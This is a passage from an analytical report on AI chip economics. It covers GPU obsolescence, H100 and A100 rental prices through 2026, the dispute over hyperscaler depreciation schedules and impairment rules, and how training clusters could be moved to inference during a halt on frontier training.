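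Software would also keep changing how far newer chips outperform older ones. SemiAnalysis says that Blackwell chips now generate 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as Hopper chips, the H100's generation, did a year earlier. Much of that increase must come from changes in software and models, because the hardware of the two generations differs by much less. During a halt in hardware, programmers could still widen the gap by improving software for the newest chips, or narrow it by improving software for older ones, as they did when they made the A100 two to three times faster than at launch.

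### The end of software support

A chip also loses value when its supplier stops writing software for it. Most AI programs use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's programming platform. CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for the Volta generation, whose main data-centre chip was the 2017 V100. A V100 still runs on CUDA 12, but its owner has to keep using older versions of many tools and may need engineers to adapt new models by hand. These limits raise the cash cost or lower the rent in the value formula, usually over several years.

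Older chips also lose value because newer ones can calculate with shorter numbers, which saves time and memory. The H100 has circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the A100 lacks, and Blackwell added 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. When developers build a model around a short format that an older chip doesn't support, the chip has to convert the numbers to a longer format and loses part of the savings.

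So far, this kind of obsolescence has been slow. Microsoft retired the V100 machines in its Azure cloud in September 2025, eight years after the chip came out, and some clouds kept the older P100 for about nine years. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) that the V100 with 32 gigabytes of memory could still run some medium-sized language models and was selling at a markup of about $200.

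An interruption could extend software support for older chips or end it early. Nvidia would have less reason to drop an old generation if it had no new one to launch. But if the interruption cost it most of its revenue, it might end support for all its chips, and owners would have to maintain the software themselves.

### What H100s and A100s have rented for

An H100 has several hourly rental prices. The list price is what a provider advertises. Spot and on-demand prices apply to short rentals that can start at any time. Contract prices are negotiated privately, usually for terms of six months to five years, and SemiAnalysis says contracts make up most of the market by value. In October 2026, an H100 cost $6.88 an hour on Amazon's on-demand list, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026), while the completed rentals in EconoTimes's report cost $2.74. Comparing a list price from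 one year with a completed-rental price from another could therefore show a misleading trend.

H100 rents were highest in 2023, when start-ups were competing for the first chips. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that rents started at about $4.70 an hour and went above $8. Customers with long contracts paid far less. SemiAnalysis put the best early deals at around $2 and described buyers who paid more than $3 as desperate. The often-quoted fall from $8 to under $2 therefore mixes the rents start-ups paid with long-contract prices.

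SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a longer record. The index combines prices from many clouds with survey data and gives the largest clouds more weight. The contract column shows the middle half of surveyed prices per GPU-hour.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | no figure | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
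| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | $2.10–2.70 |

From early 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint of one-year contract prices fell 44%, from $3.05 to $1.70. The average decline was about 20% a year, somewhat slower than the 24% implied by Epoch AI's doubling time. Obsolescence probably explains only part of the drop, since the first H100 buyers also paid extra because the chips were scarce, and that shortage eased as deliveries grew.

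The contract price then rose 38% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026, while the composite index hardly moved. SemiAnalysis explains that on-demand providers usually fix a price and let the number of customers vary, so a shortage first shows up as a lack of available chips. On-demand H100s had sold out by February. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market because it sells price data and arranges some rentals. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites Chinese sources reporting a smaller increase over roughly the same period.

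Spot prices turned later, and by July they were more than 40% above their February low, according to Dwarkesh Patel. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the data company Ornn showing that H100 rents rose 35% between January and October. List prices then rose too. Nebius, a "neocloud" (a company that mainly rents out GPUs), raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). In mid-October the median advertised price was $3.53, while the price for completed rentals was $2.74, up 4.6% from a month earlier despite a 1.8% fall in the last week.

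The most recent evidence comes from Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November 2026. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, Observer reported. That is the top of the range, and Nvidia benefits if buyers believe its chips hold their value. If the original rate was $2.00, doubling it would give $4.00, far above the $2.74 for completed rentals, so either few customers paid that much or large clusters rent for more. Still, SemiAnalysis had seen renewals at the original rate in the spring, a surprisingly high price for chips two or three years old.

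The A100's price history is longer but less complete. Amazon listed the A100 at about $4.10 an hour in November 2020 and kept that price until June 2025, when it cut the price by a third to about $2.74. Smaller clouds were already renting out A100s for $1 to $2 an hour in 2023. Ornn's figures show A100 rents in October 2026 above their January level, six years after the chip came out. An A100 uses less power than an H100, so its cash cost is probably below $0.40 an hour, and keeping it on would be worthwhile even at a rent of $1.00.

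Sale prices are harder to find than rents. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) bulletin, gives one quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server. That is 40 times the highest monthly rent for such a server in the Yangtze River Delta, 85,000 yuan. At a 10% discount rate, the buyer would need about four years at that rent to recover the price, ignoring running costs. SMM's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* reports that a Shenzhen dealer offered 128 H100 servers on five-year leases in October 2026, at almost the same rent as a monthly rental. These are asking prices in a country with restricted access to new chips, but both sellers evidently expected demand for H100s to last until around 2030.

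### Why an outclassed chip can become more valuable

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on John Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint* on 12 October 2026 that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after fully depreciating them in its accounts. His reason, as quoted by Patrick Feeley, was that "the value of even an H100" was higher than a year before because "compute continues being constrained". Zuckerberg was explaining why Meta prefers to own its data centres, and he gave no figure for the increase. The price indices support his claim, at least for rents.

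The formula p_old = p_new / s ties the old chip's rent to the new chip's rent, which isn't fixed. When factories can't meet demand, customers bid up the rent for a GB200 far beyond its full cost of $2.24, and the H100's rent can rise with it. Dylan Patel argues that in such a market a chip's price depends on the value of the work it can do now. An H100 can generate more tokens with a recent model than it could with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and those tokens are worth more because the newer model is better.

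Dwarkesh Patel estimates that an H100 should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price in July 2026, if it could run an AI as capable as a human software engineer. He acknowledges that ten million such engineers would make each additional one worth less, so his figure is best read as a guess about the first few machines to reach that level.

The 2026 shortage had other causes besides demand. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of memory chips rose so fast that server makers raised prices by even more, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters. AI labs also renewed their contracts on H100s, which kept those chips from reaching other customers. The firm adds that H100s can still offer the best value for some training work, so some customers had not yet switched to newer chips.

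Older chips kept becoming obsolete even as their rents rose. According to Ornn's data, rents for the B200, another Blackwell chip, rose 120% between January and October 2026, while the H100's rose 35%. The rent from an hour on an H100 would therefore have bought 39% less B200 time in October than in January. Rents for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but much more memory, rose 160%, so part of the difference may reflect demand for memory in particular. H100 owners were better off in dollars than at the start of the year, but worse off if they wanted to exchange their H100s for the best chips available.

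### When demand falls

A training ban could remove the scarcity that has supported these prices. Dwarkesh Patel guesses that inference takes about half of the leading labs' computing budgets, which leaves up to half for training and research. If labs could no longer put that share toward frontier training and found no other use for it, they would rent fewer chips or sublet the ones they had.

Short-term prices would probably fall first, because long contracts fix the rent for years. According to Dylan Patel, the neocloud CoreWeave has over 98% of its computing capacity on contracts longer than three years, so its income would be steady as long as its customers could pay. An owner of older H100s whose contracts were about to end would soon have to accept the lower price.

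In a glut, old chips would also be the first to be switched off. Owners of GB200s would ignore their purchase costs too, and competition could push the GB200's rent down to its cash cost, which would be about $0.60 an hour if cash cost rises with power use. For a job that ran twice as fast on a GB200, the owner of an H100 could then charge no more than $0.30 an hour, which is less than the $0.40 it costs to run the chip. The owner would switch it off, although it would have been worth running in a balanced market, at a rent of $1.12. If demand for computing later recovered, the owner could switch it on again.

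Graphics cards went through a sudden loss of this kind in 2022. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network like bitcoin's, had paid miners who used ordinary graphics cards, but on 15 September it switched to a system that needs no mining. Miners could switch to smaller currencies, but those pay out a roughly fixed number of coins however many cards compete for them. Computing power on Ethereum Classic, one of these currencies, rose several-fold within a day, so the income per card fell sharply. A card that draws 250 watts uses about 60 cents of electricity a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Most cards could no longer earn that much, so miners who followed the first retirement rule switched them off.

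Resale prices had started to fall months earlier. Nvidia's RTX 3080, which cost $699 at launch in 2020, sold second-hand for well over $1,000 in early 2022 and for less than $600 that autumn. Miners knew the switch was coming, and a card's value depends on its future earnings. The market for new cards shrank at the same time. Nvidia's gaming revenue, which included cards that miners bought, fell from $3.62 billion in the quarter ending in May 2022 to $1.57 billion in the quarter ending in October. Mining was only part of the reason. The price of ether, Ethereum's currency, had more than halved since January, retailers had too much stock, and Nvidia was about to release a faster generation.

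Gamers kept the price of used cards from falling further because they wanted them for a different purpose. H100s have no comparable group of buyers outside computing centres. The chips have no video output, and most come on boards of eight that need a special server and several kilowatts of power and cooling. If only frontier training stopped, companies that run existing models could still want H100s. If AI services lost their customers as well, the remaining buyers would mostly be scientists and engineers who run simulations, and they could choose from millions of newer chips.

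## The dispute over depreciation schedules

The largest cloud companies spread the cost of AI servers over five or six years in their accounts. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks two or three years would be more honest. The rents that H100s earned in 2026 are evidence against his view, at least for that chip. But neither figure measures how long a stockpile would stay usable, because a depreciation schedule only divides a past purchase price between years.

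### How a useful life moves profit

Under both American accounting rules (US GAAP) and international ones (IFRS), managers base an asset's useful life on how long they expect their own company to use it, and auditors check that the estimate is reasonable. IAS 16, the international standard on property and equipment, requires managers to consider expected use, physical wear, obsolescence and legal limits, and to review their estimate at least once a year.

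Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, points out that two companies with identical chips can properly choose different useful lives for them, because one may run its chips hot on constant training while the other has better cooling or lighter work. She also quotes the American accounting standard ASC 360, which defines depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation".

Cloud companies generally use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

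annual charge = (C - R) / n

Straight-line depreciation spreads an asset's cost, minus its residual value, evenly over its useful life. The residual value is what the owner expects to recover by selling the asset at the end of that life. A $40,000 accelerator with no residual value creates a depreciation expense of $6,667 a year over six years, or $13,333 a year over three. Choosing six years instead of three raises reported profit before tax by $6,667 in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three.

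The sum-of-years'-digits method charges more at the start. The charge in year k is:

charge = (C - R) × (n - k + 1) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)

Sum-of-years'-digits depreciation spreads a chip's $40,000 cost unevenly over six years. The digits one through six add up to 21, so the first year's charge is 6/21 of the cost, or $11,429, and the last year's is 1/21, or $1,905. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) notes that straight-line depreciation is only a convention, and that US rules allow any systematic method that fits how an asset's benefits run out. It cites a report that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. After three years, the chip would be valued at $20,000 under the straight-line method and $11,429 under sum-of-years'-digits.

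A company that changes its estimate of useful life does not restate earlier years. Suppose it had planned to depreciate the chip over four years, at $10,000 a year. After two years the book value is $20,000. If the company now extends the life by half, to six years, it spreads that $20,000 over the remaining four, and the annual charge falls by half, to $5,000.

The choice of life matters most while spending is growing. If spending on servers grows at a continuous rate g, the straight-line charge D is this share of current yearly spending I:

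D / I = (1 - exp(-gn)) / (gn)

When spending grows by 50% a year (g = 0.405), the annual depreciation charge is 37% of that year's spending with six-year lives and 58% with three-year lives. If spending had been flat for years, the charge would equal spending in both cases. If an interruption stopped all purchases, a company using six-year lives would, within two years, have larger charges than one using three-year lives, because it had put off more of the cost.

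### The lives that companies use

All five hyperscalers have lengthened the lives of their servers since 2020.

| Company | Changes in server life since 2020 | Latest life disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Three to four years (January 2020), four to five (January 2022), five to six (January 2024), six to five for some equipment (January 2025) | Five to six years |
| Microsoft | Three to four years (July 2020), four to six (July 2022) | Six years |
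| Alphabet | Three to four years (January 2021), four to six (January 2023) | Six years |
| Meta | Four to five years in two steps (2022), then 5.5 for most servers (January 2025) | 5.5 years for most servers |
| Oracle | Four to five years (June 2022), five to six (June 2024) | Six years |
| CoreWeave | Six years since January 2023 | Six years |

*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that hyperscalers still depreciated servers over five or six years in September 2026. Microsoft has since lengthened the life of its offices and data-centre buildings from 15 to 25 years, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. The change does not cover servers, so a building would outlast four successive sets of servers with six-year lives.

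These changes had a large effect on profit. Parker reports in *The Useful Life Question* that Microsoft expected its 2022 extension to add about $3.7 billion to operating income the following year. Alphabet's 2023 extension cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. Amazon's move to six years cut its 2024 depreciation by $3.2 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

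Amazon then partly reversed course, returning some servers and networking equipment to a five-year schedule from January 2025. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the change to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. It added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025 and reduced net income by $1.0 billion. The quarterly effect grew from $217 million at the start of the year to $392 million in the third quarter, which suggests that Amazon was buying the affected equipment quickly. Amazon had also recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in late 2024 on equipment it had decided to retire early.

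Meta made the opposite change in the same month, raising the useful life of most servers and network assets to 5.5 years. Meta (2025) expected this to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The final figure was $2.92 billion, and Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* reports that net income rose by $2.59 billion as a result.

This saving is larger than it would be if all the equipment were new. Meta owned servers and network assets that had cost $68.4 billion at the end of 2024, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Extending the useful life of a brand-new fleet of that size from five years to 5.5 would cut annual depreciation by only $1.2 billion. Much of the rest of the saving probably came from older servers. A server with one year left would have had its annual charge cut by a third, because Meta could now spread the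 same book value over 18 months.

Parker considers the split between Amazon and Meta the most important evidence in the debate, because two companies with similar hardware reached opposite conclusions within weeks, both with their auditors' approval. He takes this as a sign of how flexible the estimate is. Cooper replies that different plans for the same equipment justify different useful lives. Amazon's customers can ask for the newest chips, while Meta can move its old ones to internal work. The split is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, but it does mean that each company's estimate depends on how it uses the chips as well as on the chips themselves.

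### The case for two or three years

In a series of posts in November 2025, Burry called the longer useful lives one of the "common frauds" of the modern era and estimated that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his estimate that this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta, and Parker specifies that these percentages are for 2028.

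Burry argues that companies doubled the assumed lives of their servers while Nvidia was speeding up its releases. Nvidia used to release a new generation of chips every 18 to 24 months and now releases one about every year. Richard Jarc, an analyst whom Roytburg quotes, goes further and puts the economic life of these chips at one or two years.

Burry's $176 billion is about $59 billion a year. Mint, the Indian business newspaper, puts the five companies' combined depreciation for 2025 at $104 billion, so the error he claims is large but possible. In September 2025, *The Economist* estimated a smaller effect, with three-year lives cutting annual pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8%, and two-year lives doubling the loss. Much of the gap may exist because Burry was projecting for later years, when the companies would own far more hardware. Parker declines to endorse Burry's total without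 a model that links each year's purchases to each company's depreciation schedule.

Usvyatsky has a better explanation than fraud for why the estimated useful lives might be too long. Amazon and Alphabet extended them between 2022 and 2024, when their data centres held mostly ordinary processors, then applied the same estimates as the share of GPUs grew. She expects companies that use six years for GPUs to shorten their estimates, as Amazon did. Under US rules, however, a wrong forecast is an accounting error only if it was unreasonable when managers made it or if they failed to follow the rules.

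Cooper blames the accounting rules. IAS 16 requires a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, and US GAAP does not. Suppose a $100 million cluster consists of $70 million of accelerators that last four years and $30 million of racks, cabling and cooling that last ten. Depreciating them separately gives a charge of $20.5 million in the first year. Using a single six-year life gives $16.7 million, so early charges can be too low even if six years is a fair average.

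One step in Burry's argument is weak. A company that replaces its chips every three years may not have to record twice as much annual depreciation as one that keeps them for six, because it can sell the old ones. If the $40,000 accelerator sells for $20,000 after three years, the annual charge is $6,667, the same as under the six-year schedule. Burry therefore has to show both that large companies soon want better chips and that three-year-old chips are worth little to anyone.

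### The case for five or six years

Nvidia answered Burry with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts. According to *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* (Dubach, 2025), the company argued that its customers' depreciation schedules of four to six years were justified because A100s from 2020 were still running at high utilisation and had "meaningful economic value". Burry replied that he stood by his analysis.

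The cloud companies make a similar case. Amazon attributed its 2022 extension to continuous improvements in hardware, software and data-centre design. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said at a conference on 18 November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Google's seven-year-old TPUs were still busy in 2025.

High utilisation is limited evidence of a long useful life, because it shows only that the A100s still in service earn more than their cash cost and leaves out any that their owners have retired. Nvidia also has an interest in its chips being seen as long-lived, since it would sell fewer if customers believed that each one lasted only two years.

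Rents are stronger evidence. The H100s from the first large deliveries, in 2023, were three years old in 2026. Burry's longer schedule would value them at zero by then, yet they were renting for several times their cash cost. This was partly due to a shortage, which could end. Even so, a two- or three-year life now looks wrong for the H100, because owners have rented these chips out profitably for three years and can rent them out again.

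Cooper adds that companies have a reason to choose realistic useful lives for their equipment. If they assume too long a life, they must eventually shorten it, which raises later depreciation charges, or book a loss when they retire equipment early. Amazon did both within a few months. However, Cooper acknowledges that companies may leave such losses out of the adjusted profit figures they prefer investors to look at, which weakens the incentive.

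### Rajgopal's three questions

Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, thinks both sides infer too much from whether old chips still run. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) asks separately whether the company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep its competitive position, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. A company could depreciate its chips at the right rate and still lose money on them.

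He reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to find out how much an outsider can learn, and put his assumptions in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals. It also doesn't rent out computing power, so its accounts are easier to interpret.

A large part of Meta's fleet is too new to test a 5.5-year estimate. The cost of its servers and network assets rose from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion during 2025, so at least 30% of the year-end total, by cost, was less than a year old. The true share is higher if Meta also retired some equipment. These figures include ordinary servers and network switches as well as accelerators.

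The same figures show how much Meta's profit depends on the assumed useful life. Meta's average holding in 2025 was about $83 billion at cost. Depreciating that over 5.5 years gives a yearly charge of $15.1 billion, while depreciating it over three years gives $27.7 billion. After tax, at the rate implied by Meta's disclosure, the difference is about $11 billion, or 18% of its $60.5 billion profit. This is an upper estimate, because servers already older than three years would carry no charge on the shorter schedule, but it is close to Burry's 20.8% for 2028. Anyone who accepts his three-year life should probably also accept a percentage close to his, so the dispute is about useful life.

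Rajgopal also lists several ways to value a chip, which people in this debate often mix up. They are historical cost, the basis of book value; market price; value in use, or what the chip will earn inside the business; and replacement value, or the cost of buying the same computing capability now. He adds a measure of spending, maintenance capex, which is what a company must spend to hold its position.

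The third question, about returns, doesn't depend on the schedule. Dubach calculates what Alphabet would need to earn on $90 billion of AI spending. Depreciation over five years comes to $18 billion a year, and a 10% cost of capital adds $9 billion. To cover both at a 70% margin, Alphabet would need about $40 billion of extra revenue a year. Assuming a six-year life reduces that figure to $34 billion, but Alphabet would have paid the same price for the same chips. The longer schedule lowers the revenue Alphabet actually needs only if the chips earn money in the sixth year.

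An interruption might change how much maintenance capex a lab needs. Today a lab has to keep buying chips because its competitors do. If a treaty stopped them all, each could hold its position with much less spending, and Rajgopal's second question would become less pressing. A company cut off alone would fall behind as its competitors kept buying.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The table compares the book value of a $40,000 accelerator with its replacement value at two rates of progress. At the slower rate, which is Epoch AI's, performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. At the faster rate, the upper end of Dylan Patel's range, the cost of computing falls 2.7-fold every two years.

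| End of year | Straight line, six years | Sum-of-years'-digits, six years | Straight line, three years | Replacement value, slower progress | Replacement value, faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33,300 | $28,600 | $26,700 | $30,300 | $24,300 |
| 2 | $26,700 | $19,000 | $13,300 | $23,000 | $14,800 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $11,400 | $0 | $17,400 | $9,000 |
| 4 | $13,300 | $5,700 | $0 | $13,200 | $5,500 |
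| 5 | $6,700 | $1,900 | $0 | $10,000 | $3,300 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $7,600 | $2,000 |

If Epoch AI is right, the companies' six-year schedule closely matches replacement value, staying within $4,000 of it for the first four years. If the faster rate is right, the six-year schedule overstates the chip's value by more than $11,000 after two years, and sum-of-years'-digits depreciation comes much closer. At that rate, Burry's three-year schedule matches replacement value well for two years but then drops to zero too early. A company could therefore choose the right useful life and still spread the charges over it in the wrong pattern. Replacement value does not account for shortages or the extra power that old chips use, so it cannot settle the dispute alone.

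The most useful disclosure would show, for each year's purchases, how many chips are still in service, what they are used for, what they earn after cash costs, and how old the rest were when the company retired them. Burry would have a strong case if most of the chips bought in 2023 and 2024 were earning less than their cash costs by 2027. If most were still profitable in 2028, after supply had caught up with demand, the companies' case would be stronger. Resale prices in an ordinary market would also help, since they reflect what buyers expect a chip to earn.

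Companies publish little about the depreciation of their AI hardware. Mint notes that none of the five hyperscalers lists depreciation as a separate line on its income statement. A new American accounting standard will require companies to break down their expenses, starting in 2028 for most. That should make total depreciation easier to follow, but readers still won't be able to tell from the total how old the accelerators are.

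### What the accounts do with idle hardware

Paragraph 55 of IAS 16 requires a company to keep depreciating a cluster while it is switched off, unless the cluster is already fully depreciated. ASC 360 has the same effect because it doesn't allow a company to treat a temporarily idle asset as abandoned. The six-year accelerator would therefore still depreciate by $6,667 a year in a sealed hall.

As an exception, a company that depreciates its chips by hours of computing could record no depreciation during a shutdown. This would rarely apply, because cloud companies generally use the straight-line method for servers.

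Hardware that has never entered service is different, because companies haven't started depreciating it in their accounts. Jim Morrow, an investor who shares Burry's view, told Roytburg that $35 billion of GPUs waiting for power meant a billion dollars of depreciation every month. That is about right as economic depreciation over a three-year life, but GPUs still waiting for their first power connection would normally carry no accounting charge. Alphabet alone had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025, up from $50.6 billion a year earlier, according to edgar.tools (2026), though that total also includes unfinished buildings.

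An owner might have two identical accelerators when an interruption begins, one just installed and one still in its crate. After two years in which neither was used, the accounts would value the installed one at $26,667 and the crated one at $40,000, unless the owner had written the crated one down.

If the owner decides to abandon the hardware, it must shorten the remaining depreciation period so that the book value falls to scrap value by the time it stops using the equipment. If the owner puts the cluster up for sale and expects to sell it within a year, depreciation stops, and the owner records the cluster at its current book value or its expected sale proceeds, whichever is lower.

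A write-down, or impairment, is separate from scheduled depreciation. Under ASC 360, a company must test an asset for impairment when events suggest that the company may not recover the asset's book value. Such events include a sharp fall in market price, a change in the law or a big change in how the company uses the asset. IAS 36, the international standard on impairment, also lists an asset becoming idle as a warning sign. A ban on frontier training would therefore probably lead to impairment tests, but a test does not always result in a loss.

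The American test first compares book value with the cash the asset will bring in, without discounting for time. The company writes the asset down to fair value, roughly what it would sell for, only if that cash falls short of book value. The international test compares book value with the higher of two amounts: the discounted value of future cash and the sale price after selling costs.

Suppose a two-year pause begins when the installed accelerator is two years old and has a book value of $26,667. Its owner expects to earn nothing from it during the pause and then a fixed sum in each of the last two years. The owner could sell the chip today for $15,000 and uses a 10% discount rate.

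| Expected earnings in each of the last two years | American write-down | International write-down |
|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | None | about $6,600 |
| $13,000 | about $11,700 | about $8,000 |

If the forecast is $14,000 a year, the undiscounted total is $28,000 and the American test requires no write-down. If the forecast falls to $13,000 a year, the total is $26,000, just below book value, and the owner must write off $11,700. A small change in how long managers expect a pause to last could have the same effect.

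The impairment test usually covers a group of assets that earn money together. An idle training cluster might be grouped with a profitable cloud service, whose income could support the book value of both. The absence of a write-down is therefore weak evidence that a particular idle cluster has kept its value. A lab with only training clusters and no other income would have less to support their book value.

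The rules also differ on whether a write-down can be reversed. IAS 36 requires a company to reverse an impairment if the estimates behind it improve, up to the book value the asset would have had without the write-down. ASC 360 forbids reversals for equipment the company continues to hold and use. An American lab could therefore write its cluster down to almost nothing early in a pause and later train a frontier model on it while its book value was still close to zero.

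### Reading a schedule during an interruption

When managers set or last reviewed a six-year schedule, they expected to have customers, spare parts and a steady supply of better chips. An interruption could remove any of these. If chip design and production stopped two years after a purchase, technical progress would no longer lower the hardware's replacement value. At Epoch AI's rate, the $40,000 accelerator would have fallen to about $23,000 by then. Leaving scarcity aside, it would stay near that value while its book value fell to zero over the next four years.

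Changes to a depreciation schedule are more informative than its length. Amazon accepted lower profits when it shortened some useful lives and retired equipment early, so its stated reason was probably sincere. An extension is harder to interpret because it raises profit whether or not the hardware lasts. Neither kind of change shows much about whether hardware is suitable for frontier training, since a company may plan to use a chip for easier work in the last three years of its life.

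A company's asset register would be more useful than its book values for estimating a stockpile. The register normally lists what the company bought and when each item entered and left service. An inspector could use it to estimate how many accelerators of each generation remain, then check a sample of them. A seven-year-old cluster would add nothing to net book value, even if every chip in it still worked.

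## Moving training clusters to inference

A lab that has to stop training can use most of its chips for inference (answering customers' requests) instead. The same models of chip do both jobs, and in 2026 companies wanted more inference than they could get. But training and inference strain different parts of a chip. Older chips are worse at inference than you would expect from their raw speed, and inference makes little use of the network that joins thousands of chips for training.

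### How much capacity a halt would free

At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That year it split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, which covers everything from small experiments to the final training run that produces a released model.

R&D took a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, $5 billion of it on R&D, and that most of the R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. That finding is dated, because OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled during 2025. The estimate for 2025 does not separate experiments from final runs.

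The number of chips a ban would free depends heavily on what it covers. If final training runs took a fifth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, a ban on those runs alone would have freed a tenth of the company's total capacity, or about 170,000 H100-equivalents. A ban on all R&D would have freed about 870,000.

Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. These estimates are rough because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) instead infers computing power from electricity use and spending, and its range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 million to 2.5 million. If all five labs spent half their compute on R&D, as OpenAI did, halting that work completely would have freed about three million H100-equivalents, or a fifth of the world's stock.

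Moving the training clusters to inference would have added about a quarter to the capacity available for work other than frontier training. The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so a halt would have added about eleven weeks' growth at once. There would probably have been work for the chips, though rents might have fallen. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

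Some R&D computing is already inference. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Generating the attempts uses a chip in the same way as answering a customer. Researchers also use inference when they give work to coding agents, models that write and run software over many steps. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use, at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. A lab could switch the chips doing this work to serving customers with little new engineering.

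OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. A lab with a three-year contract has to pay whether or not it trains, so a halt would give it a strong reason to serve more customers with the chips or sublet them. SpaceX already rents out part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, even though no rule has stopped it from training. Its Colossus 2 site holds 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

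### What each job needs from a chip

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and builds a working memory of it, called the cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* explains that the chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, while decode depends mainly on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, because it must read the model's weights for every new token.

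A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. For a model with P parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each pass through the model takes about:

arithmetic time = 2 × P × N / F

memory time = P × b / W

N is the number of tokens the chip processes at once, F is the number of operations it performs per second, b is the number of bytes per parameter, and W is the chip's memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read per second. The longer of the two times determines the chip's speed.

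An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. For a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, processing a 10,000-token prompt takes 0.7 seconds of arithmetic but only 0.02 seconds of memory reading. Generating one token for one user still takes 0.02 seconds of memory reading but only 0.00007 seconds of arithmetic, so the arithmetic circuits would be busy about 0.3% of the time.

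Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, so that a single read of the weights produces one token for each of them. An H100 would spend equal time on arithmetic and reading memory at about 300 users, but the cache usually takes up too much memory to serve that many. If the model were built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, a conversation of 262,000 tokens would need about 43 gigabytes of cache at 8 bits. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for the model and 13 such conversations. Newer designs need less cache, and Amazon reports that a technique in its coming Trainium4 chip shrank the cache by a factor of 3.5 in internal tests.

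Training needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. It also needs far more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.1 terabytes, the memory of 14 H100s, before counting the text it trains on. Companies use many more chips than that to finish in weeks what would take months on a few systems, and the chips have to combine their results after every step.

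| Work | Main limit | Chips that work closely together |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a prompt | Arithmetic | One to a few dozen |
| Generating text | Memory bandwidth and capacity | One to about a rack |
| Frontier training | Arithmetic and the links between chips | Thousands or more |

When a training cluster moves to inference, most of the network capacity between racks goes unused because copies of a model that serve different customers don't need to exchange results. Much of the fast storage that saved the state of training runs also goes unused, as does much of each chip's arithmetic capacity during decode.

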